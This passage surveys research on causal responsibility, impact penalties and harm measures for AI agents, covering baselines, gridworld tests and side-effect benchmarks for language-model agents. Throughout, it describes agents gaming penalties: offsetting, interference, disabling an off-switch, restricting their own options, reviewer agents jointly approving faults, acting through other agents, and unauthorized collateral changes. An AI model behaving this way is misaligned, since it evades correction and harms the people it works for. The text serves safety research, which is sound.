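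Ignorance can produce gaps too. If the coding agent and both reviewers expected the change to work, each has degree of blame 0 for the fault. The usual remedy is to assess blame using the beliefs an agent ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this for a drunk driver who thought the drive was safe.

Qi and colleagues apply the idea to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They call an error avoidable if the human, deciding alone, would have got the case right, and inevitable if the human would have made the same mistake. They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not, using a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor.

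| Error | Who is responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |

For the 83 errors in the middle row, asking for help would have changed nothing, so not asking fails the but-for test. Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible anyway, because a reliable system should always consider that a human might do better. They present this as a departure from measures based on real-world probabilities. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already let the assessor choose which probabilities to use, and they would also fault the AI for not asking if asking could have been expected to help.

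Under this rule, only the human is responsible for an error once the AI has flagged the case. This gives designers an incentive to avoid responsibility by making the system flag almost everything. The doctor would then be responsible for nearly every mistake, including those made because there were too many X-rays to review properly.

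## Impact penalties and the baseline they compare against

Scores for responsibility and blame are mostly useful after something has gone wrong. An impact penalty is meant to prevent the damage by reducing an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task requires. Researchers developed the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

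An AI agent's reward usually covers only its task. If a robot earns points for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the reward doesn't discourage the robot from breaking the vase. No designer can list every object the robot should leave alone. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require.

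Some irreversible changes are part of the task, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward instead. At each step t the agent receives:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

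In *SafeLife 1.0*, which presents a test environment for side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote that a full account of an agent's effects would need "theories of causality and moral responsibility", and they set that task aside as too large. But choosing a baseline already relies on a theory of causation, because the baseline determines which changes count as the agent's own.

### Three baselines

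| Baseline | State used for comparison at step t | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀, the world when the agent began | Interference |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world if the agent had done nothing from the start | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action | Delayed effects |

An impact penalty with a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every change, whoever makes it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world no longer matches its starting state. An agent that only needs to walk past therefore has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, a behaviour they called interference.

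The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer also eats it in the world where the agent does nothing. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

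*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues then adopted a variant in a revision of their 2018 paper.

### Inaction as a but-for test

Krakovna explained on AXRP that the inaction baseline separates the agent's effects from everything else that happens. Any difference from the world where the agent does nothing is "considered to be caused by the agent". This is the but-for test with inaction as the only alternative, and it misses the same causes that the but-for test misses.

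In running case 1, agent B would have deleted the folder at 12:05 if agent A had done nothing. The folder is gone in the end either way, so agent A receives no penalty if the penalty is based on the final state. A penalty calculated at every step would count only the difference between 12:00 and 12:05. Agent A would then receive a penalty for deleting the folder early, which shrinks towards zero as the two jobs get closer together. In running case 2, each reviewer's approval makes no difference given that the other also approved, so a team could apply an impact penalty to both reviewers and neither would receive any penalty for the faulty merge.

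Krakovna and colleagues described the same kind of failure in their own baseline. An agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving safely. The crash is like agent B's job because it would have produced the outcome but never happened.

They suggested a better default, such as continuing to follow the road, but found it hard to define one without referring to the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that comparing against inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. An inaction baseline can also discourage the right action. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent that compares steering with doing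 nothing may conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

Under the stepwise baseline, an omission never incurs a penalty. A monitoring agent that lets a faulty command through by doing nothing has no measured impact, even if blocking such commands is its only job.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty for side effects. They based their experiment on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashed a vat to save a child trapped inside. In one layout, a vat with a person in it stood on the agent's shortest path to its goal. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a stepwise penalty, it did so in 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% only when the researchers added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation.

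### Measuring the deviation

A designer also has to decide how to measure the distance between the actual state and the baseline. One approach asks how easily the agent could get from one to the other. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′).

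This measure does not reflect how much damage the agent did. Any irreversible change makes the baseline unreachable, so the agent pays the maximum of 1 whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead takes the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases, everything else in it is reversible, and γ is 1. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the half of the states in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, only a quarter of the states remain reachable, and the deviation is 3/4. The deviation therefore increases with the number of broken vases, but slowly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one gives 1/2 and breaking all of them gives just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states by how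 much people value them.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards 𝓡, which stand for other things someone might want the agent to do:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

V(s) is the most reward the agent could get from state s under a given auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues generated these functions at random and found that as few as five could produce cautious behaviour, presumably because breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve.

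Because of the absolute value bars, the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that the agent would be penalized for disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables the switch, so a measure that counted only losses would allow this. The drawback is that the formula also penalizes useful improvements.

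Neither measure avoids human values altogether. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it produces. The AI may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Krakovna accepted on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably has to include some information about what people care about.

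### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in gridworlds, which are simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. Two of the gridworlds were the sushi restaurant and the vase on a belt. In the third, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take the quickest route by pushing the box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

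The agents used tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. They trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A score hidden from the agents ranged from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

| Environment | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | Safe | Safe |
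| Vase | Safe | Offsetting in five of eight versions | Safe |
| Box | Unsafe with unreachability | Unsafe with unreachability | Unsafe with unreachability |

In the sushi environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties reduced the score to 0. The unreachability penalty did no harm, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

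In the vase environment, the inaction baseline led to offsetting whenever lifting the vase carried a penalty, except in one version with mixed results. Versions that counted only irreversible losses avoided offsetting, because the agent could always put the vase back, so there was no penalty to undo. In the box environment, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. Pushing the box in any direction made the earlier state unreachable, so the agent had no reason to take the longer route.

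Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures fairly convincing, since none of the eight values prevented them. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer outside a test environment has no hidden score to consult. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of β may be narrow, so gradually lowering β could turn an agent that does nothing directly into one that does damage.

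Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, mostly with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment. The agent with the attainable utility penalty and the stepwise baseline behaved well in all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, the agent put a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt. When the penalty counted only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off-switch.

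### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline handles delayed harm poorly. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off and breaks three steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step. A simple comparison of the actual state with the baseline state therefore shows no difference when the vase breaks.

Turner and colleagues calculated how large the error can be. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. If it disables the switch at once, it can earn 1/(1 − γ). If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and earn γ/(1 − γ). The penalty is the difference, only 1. Comparing the agent's action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ in their experiments.

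The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first rollout but not the second, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at one future step. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step, giving later steps less weight, but their calculation assumed a world without chance events.

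Rollouts can misjudge an action that is safe only because of what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the agent in the rollout takes off but then cannot prepare for landing.

They also fail to give the agent a reason to undo the harmful effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and others, describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Because an open door is now the default, closing it may even add to the penalty.

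The same problem can be more dangerous on a road. Suppose a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the car accelerates, and the agent is penalized then. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision is part of the baseline. Braking would not remove the earlier penalty and might itself count as an impact. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unharmed, so the agent would have a reason to stop.

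Krakovna favoured the stepwise baseline in the revised paper, but she later told AXRP that she no longer thought it was the right choice, and gave the open door as an example. She preferred the ordinary inaction baseline, with a task reward that covers the result the designer wants to keep. For example, an agent that earns a reward for every step the vase stays intact has no reason to put the vase back on the belt.

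Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage. Some tasks have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal graph to separate the consequences of completing the task from the effects of steps taken along the way. The agent would leave the task's consequences alone but could undo the other effects. In the shopping example, it would keep the groceries and close the door. They give no general method for tasks without a goal state.

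Chance events are a further difficulty. In Krakovna's example, a customer has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. If the customer was going to come, the agent should not take the sushi away. If not, destroying the sushi is a side effect. An average over both possibilities cannot distinguish these cases. A simulator can reuse the same random numbers with and without the agent's action, but this is impossible in the real world.

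Wainwright and Eckersley instead compared averages over 1,000 later states with and without the agent's actions. This makes sense where any small act eventually changes everything, as with the weather. But the comparison measures how the agent changed what typically happens, which may not show whether the agent caused a particular loss.

### Paying to limit its own options

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Impact penalties can produce this behaviour because they depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

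Suppose the agent's task is to walk four steps to a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button, and its attainable value is 0.9ⁿ when the agent is n steps away from that button. The agent starts seven steps from the red button and finishes three steps from it. The attainable value rises from 0.48 to 0.73, so under the stepwise baseline the penalties for the walk add up to 0.25, even though the agent never presses the red button.

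Now suppose the agent can first make itself unable to press the red button before its eighth step. This lowers the attainable value from 0.48 to 0.43, for a single penalty of 0.05. The walk then adds no penalty, because moving closer no longer lets the agent press the button any sooner. The agent has cut its total penalty from 0.25 to 0.05 by giving up an option it was never going to use.

The argument applies to all three baselines. With the starting-state or ordinary inaction baseline, the penalty compares the agent with one that stays seven steps from the red button. An agent standing three steps away can remove its penalty by ensuring that it would always need seven steps to press that button. Some restrictions of this kind are welcome, since an agent that gives up options has less power to misuse. But in this example the agent still takes the same walk and presses the same blue button,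 and the restriction lowers only the measured impact.

### Effects through other people and agents

People react to what an agent does. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow for this by treating each reaction as part of the new default once it has happened. A designer must still decide whether to penalize the agent for reactions it could predict, and either choice has a drawback.

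If the agent is penalized for what other people do in response to its actions, it has a reason to control them. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about an AI that invents a cure for cancer. People who recover will do many things they would not otherwise have done, and penalizing the agent for those things could lead it to produce a cure that nobody can use. Krakovna considered the problem unsolved.

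If the penalty excludes others' reactions, the agent can do damage through them. In a variant of running case 1, agent A could tell agent B that the folder is obsolete and let B delete it. A would incur no penalty for the deletion because it would be B's reaction.

The danger that the agent will control people may be smaller than it seems, because preventing people from acting is itself a large impact. A penalty that includes people's reactions might instead make the agent reluctant to influence them. This would discourage manipulation, but it would also discourage useful advice.

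A compromise based on the legal doctrine of intervening acts would hold an agent responsible for what people did because of its lies or threats, but not for what patients freely chose to do after being cured. Applying this rule requires distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, which is the kind of value judgment impact measures were supposed to avoid. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to agent B, which may be a scheduled program that makes no choices.

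### Side effects of language-model agents

These penalties have been difficult to use outside small simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says they are limited to relatively simple environments, such as gridworlds, because the agent must be able to observe the full state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an attainable-utility term in a design for agents that accept human correction. It reports that the term works in conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but leaves its use in agents that run tools for hours to future work.

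Researchers still use baselines. Tong and colleagues used stepwise inaction in their gridworld. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility to language-model agents. They compare each action with a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing, which they acknowledge can be hard to specify.

Recent tests of language-model agents often judge side effects by what the user permitted rather than against a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change the agent successfully made and counts any that are not on the list, apart from routine bookkeeping, as collateral damage. An example is a comment added to an internal ticket when the user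 asked only for a reply to a customer.

Eleven models attempted every task, and 15.2% of the runs included collateral damage. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though several of the developers have since released stronger models. Across all models, the rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything.

Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage. Much of this comes from the ambiguous tasks, which counted as successes automatically because they had no goal to fail. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

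This method handles running case 1 better than an inaction baseline does. If nobody authorised agent A to delete the folder, A's deletion counts, whatever agent B would have done five minutes later. B's job changed nothing, so it does not count. The test compares A's act with a rule, so it does not require working out what would have happened otherwise. But this also means that it measures disobedience rather than harm. An unauthorised comment counts in the same way as an unauthorised deletion, while an authorised change with disastrous consequences does not count.

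In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) apply the older concern with irreversible changes to individual tools, labelling each by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. An agent must get the user's confirmation before using an irreversible tool, such as one that sends email, because a message can't be taken back once it has been read. A program can check whether the agent got confirmation from a record of its calls, without computing which states remain reachable.

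Labels and lists of changes can miss a loss of options that a reachability measure would detect. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where reading something prevents them from making a change they will need to make later. The effect is irreversible within the episode, but evaluations that look for unauthorised changes count the reading as harmless or, at most, as a wasted call.

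## Penalising only harms the agent actually caused

Other methods penalise harm instead of unauthorised changes, so the agent may change its surroundings unless it causes someone a worse outcome. These methods require a definition of harm as well as a test of causation, and researchers disagree about both.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed one definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They compare how well off the user is with how well off the user would have been if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo. Suppose the agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. If ā is the default action and U is the user's utility, the harm is:

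h(a, x, y) = Σ over y\* of P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here y\* ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have had. The probability is conditional on what actually happened, because the actual outcome often provides information about the case.

The main example from Richens and colleagues has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors favour treatment 1.

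Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 causes no harm, because any patient who dies after taking it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. If its effect is independent of whether a patient would have recovered anyway, the harm to each patient it kills is 0.5. It kills 20% of patients, so its expected harm is 0.1.

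An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

The weight λ is the agent's "harm aversion". The agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. The formula resembles an impact penalty, but it penalises loss to the user instead of distance between states.

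A simpler way to get the same behaviour is to score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but this works only while the drugs' effects stay the same. If treatment 1 became the one that kills some patients and treatment 2 the one that sometimes has no effect, with both recovery rates still at 80%, an agent scored only on its actions and their outcomes would still choose treatment 1.

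Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback. If the user cares enough about outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. Harm is needless when another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely. The penalty that Richens and colleagues propose avoids needless harm in every environment, but only if the agent knows the causal model of the changed environment.

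They also applied the penalty to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the average effect by only 2%. These figures depend on an assumption about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which no trial can measure.

### Causing an outcome below a default

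Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Under their definition, X = x harms a person when two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome o has a lower utility than the default d.
2. For some x′ and some better outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has its modified Halpern–Pearl meaning, so we may hold other facts at their actual values when we change X. "Strict" harm also requires that setting X to x′, with nothing else held fixed, would not have led to an even worse outcome.

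*Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines the amount of harm as max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), using whichever alternative makes it largest. If the default is being cured, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would otherwise have killed. Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die after taking it but would have survived on treatment 2.

Treatment 2 is more harmful under both measures, but their results for treatment 1 differ because Beckers and colleagues compare it with every available option. Richens and colleagues reply that if a drug helps some patients less than another drug would, doctors normally call it less effective for them, not harmful.

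### Preemption and failing to help

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, Alice's theft does no harm, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. They therefore add a version that leaves out chosen effects of the act. If we leave out Alice's effect on Eve, then Eve still steals nothing when we imagine that Alice doesn't steal the clubs. Bob keeps them in that case, so Alice's theft counts as a harm. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict by holding fixed that Eve stole nothing. In running case 1, either method keeps DB at 0, so agent A's deletion counts as a harm to the folder's owner.

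Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to leave out gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues defend that freedom with two stories that share the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They think Alice harmed Bob in the first story but did not harm him, in the relevant sense, in the second. To get both answers, the modeller has to leave out Eve's response in the first story and include it in the second. With suitable defaults, the definition from Beckers and colleagues counts both acts as harm and neither as strict harm.

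Running case 2 is also a problem for both definitions. The second reviewer's approval is not an effect of the first reviewer's, so there is no effect to leave out, and the formula of Richens and colleagues gives each approval zero harm. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the two approvals cause harm together, but neither does alone.

Cases of failing to help someone are easier to handle, provided the default is chosen correctly. In Beckers and colleagues' version of one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. If the default action is keeping the clubs, or the default utility is Robin's utility without them, Batman did no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default action becomes giving him the clubs and the default utility becomes his utility with them, so Batman did harm him.

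A single default utility can give the wrong result when it is used to judge two people's actions. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve later robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. To count Eve as harming Bob, the default utility must be higher than his utility when robbed. But with that default, Alice also harmed Bob, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Using a separate default action for each person avoids this, since Alice's default can be keeping her clubs.

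Measuring harm against a default action can also give the wrong result. Suppose a doctor treats a patient according to the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, which Beckers and colleagues consider plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that here we should compare with no treatment. That gives the right result, but a designer may then need a new default for each question about harm.

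### Two reinforcement-learning methods

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *DID I DO THAT?*, try to separate what a game-playing agent controls from what would normally happen around it. They do not use inaction as the comparison, because doing nothing also has effects: an agent that stands still beside a bomb loses health. They use an average instead:

Controlled effect = actual change − average change over the available actions

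The agent can't try every action at once, so a neural network estimates the two parts. One branch receives only the current screen, and the other also receives the agent's action. Training pushes the first branch to predict as much of the change as it can, which leaves the second to predict whatever depends on the action.

Corcoll and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 samples of random play, then tested it in three simple games and in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They checked whether the pixels it marked as controlled were enough to identify what had changed, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.78 for boxes the agent pushed, against 0.32 for a rival method based on predicting the agent's action. For lights the agent switched on from a distance, the scores were 0.93 and 0.41. For the agent's own position in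 *Montezuma's Revenge*, they were 0.66 and 0.42.

Corcoll and colleagues used the result to encourage exploration, and agents that earned a bonus for controlling new things quickly learned to sort boxes. A designer who wanted to penalise harm instead would have to reverse the sign and specify which effects are bad. The average is also a crude measure of normality. If two of three available actions lead to an injury, two thirds of the injury counts as normal. Corcoll and colleagues call their measure "far from ideal" and think a better one would depend on context.

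Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, builds a penalty for harms the agent actually caused. In the example, a camper earns 10 for lighting a fire at a safe site or 20 at an unsafe one that is easier to reach. The unsafe fire burns down the forest, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway, so the camper loses 100 either way. The total is −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary agent learns to burn down the forest.

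Herlau's method needs a causal model from the designer. When the forest burns, the algorithm uses the original Halpern–Pearl definition to list the causes. It then estimates how far the agent's choices brought each cause forward:

Blame = 1 − (expected steps until the event, given the agent's action) ÷ (longest expected delay the agent could have achieved)

The agent's penalty is 100 times the highest blame assigned to any cause. Lighting an unsafe fire itself gets a blame close to 1, because the agent could have put it off indefinitely. The pyromaniac's action gets a blame close to 0, since the agent cannot affect when it happens.

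In the main experiment, the estimates were 0.989 for the unsafe fire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's. Herlau trained 50 agents with the causal penalty, which camped safely and averaged −90.0 on the original rewards, and 50 ordinary agents, which averaged −80.0. This shows that a learning algorithm can use actual causation, but it provides little evidence about larger problems because the test had one moral choice and a handful of variables that Herlau specified by hand.

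### Four cases under four tests

The table applies four causal tests to an agent's act in four cases. The first two are the running cases. In the third, the driving agent spills coffee that would otherwise have spilled in a crash. In the fourth, an agent persuades an employee to delete a folder that the employee would otherwise have kept. The normality-based test is Halpern and Hitchcock's.

| Agent's act | But-for | Modified HP | NESS | Normality-based |
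|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's deletion, case 1 | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause if neither job should have run |
| One approval, case 2 | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause if reviewers normally reject faults |
| Spilling the coffee | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Persuading the employee | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause, but a weaker one if the employee acted maliciously |

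The coffee row assumes that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing. The modified version then holds fixed that the car did not crash. In this witness, the car follows a winding road with nobody steering, which is too abnormal for Halpern and Hitchcock's test. If we add careful driving as an alternative, the spill passes all four tests. In this case, therefore, a better list of alternatives matters more than a better definition of causation.

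The last row follows an example that Halpern and Hitchcock take from law. Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if he does so maliciously, the law no longer treats her as one. They model this by adding variables for each person's state of mind and ranking the states by how culpable they are, so whether Anne counts as a cause depends on Bob's state of mind. Similarly, persuasion is a weaker cause if the employee already bore a grudge and knew that colleagues needed the folder. This may suit a court, but a penalty based on it would encourage an agent to look for people willing to do wrong.

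The NESS test gives the same result in every row, so it cannot by itself determine which acts deserve a penalty. In Wright's procedure, which Sarmiento and colleagues adopt, an investigator first identifies wrongful conduct and then asks whether it contributed to the harm.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, treats working out the effects of a possible intervention and working out what caused a past outcome as different problems that need different methods. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing past harm, uses the NESS test for the second problem. A penalty belongs with the first, since it guides a choice the agent has not yet made. If the folder's owner will lose the folder whatever agent A does, the owner has little reason to care which agent deletes it.

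A penalty for actual causation can even make the agent's choice worse. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead, too late for Bob, its driver, to take over. It can hit a fence, which injures Bob (utility 0.5), or carry on into the stationary car, which injures him severely (utility 0). Being unhurt has a utility of 1, which is also the default utility.

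If the car hits the fence, we can hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence, so the harm is 0.5. If the car carries on, its only alternative is the fence, so the harm is again 0.5. Minimising this measure would therefore give the car no reason to choose a mild injury over a severe one. Counting only strict harm solves the problem, because hitting the fence no longer counts. But the condition that excludes it compares the outcome with what would really have happened otherwise, as the but-for test does.

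Richens and colleagues give an example in which strict harm doesn't help. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision strictly harmed the soldier. Penalising strict harm would therefore penalise an agent in the officer's place for a death it could not have prevented.

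These examples favour a penalty based on the difference the agent makes, but such a penalty is easy to exploit. Suppose both reviewers in running case 2 are learning agents, and rejecting a change takes slightly more effort than approving it. Both can then learn to approve every faulty change, since neither is penalised as long as the other also approves. A NESS penalty would prevent this if it outweighed the extra effort of rejecting a change.

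An agent could also avoid the penalty by encouraging another agent to schedule a deletion and then deleting the folder first. Even without such a scheme, the penalty depends on a forecast, so if the model wrongly predicts that B's job would have run, agent A isn't penalised for a loss that only it would have caused.

Under a penalty based on actual causation, an agent can instead let someone else do the damage. Under the modified version, agent A can avoid the penalty by waiting five minutes for B to delete the folder. Herlau's camper likewise has no reason to stop the pyromaniac, because it receives almost no penalty for a fire that somebody else starts.

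A mixed penalty looks more promising than either, and Beckers's degree of responsibility could supply one. Its first term, the avoidable increase in the chance of harm, would give the camper a reason to stop the pyromaniac if it could. Its second term, weighted by α, would penalise each reviewer for causing a fault that the other was certain to approve. But α would have to be large enough to outweigh the effort of rejecting a change, and small enough that the agent would not allow more harm just to avoid causing harm itself.

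### The cost of a model and a default

Except for the one that Corcoll's measure might support, these penalties all need a causal model, which data alone may not supply. In the treatment example, a trial would show that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover on either drug. Given those rates, each drug could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20% of all patients who take it when they would have recovered without it. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the example's added assumptions about how each drug works.

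*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates the harm for each record in a dataset, subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome and then trains a policy. The method reduced harm in simulations while keeping outcomes relatively good, but errors in the harm estimates carry over into the policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm using the AI system's own internal model. Under that definition, an agent with a mistaken model may expect no harm from a dangerous act.

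Even with a correct model, the calculation may be too slow. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act did harm is as hard as deciding whether it was a cause, though they expect most practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their model of one drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. An approximate search might help, such as the one by Reyd and colleagues, which lets the user supply the main causal test and so substitute another definition.

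The default can change the agent's choice even when everyone agrees on the facts. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing her. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery causes an expected harm of p, so an agent that minimises harm operates. If the patient is used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5p, so the agent leaves her on the medication.

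They also object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. This objection is strong against minimising harm alone, but weaker against the penalty Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts benefits. Under that penalty, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent prefers Treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3. The designer still has to choose λ, and in the aripiprazole example Richens and colleagues considered values as high as 100.

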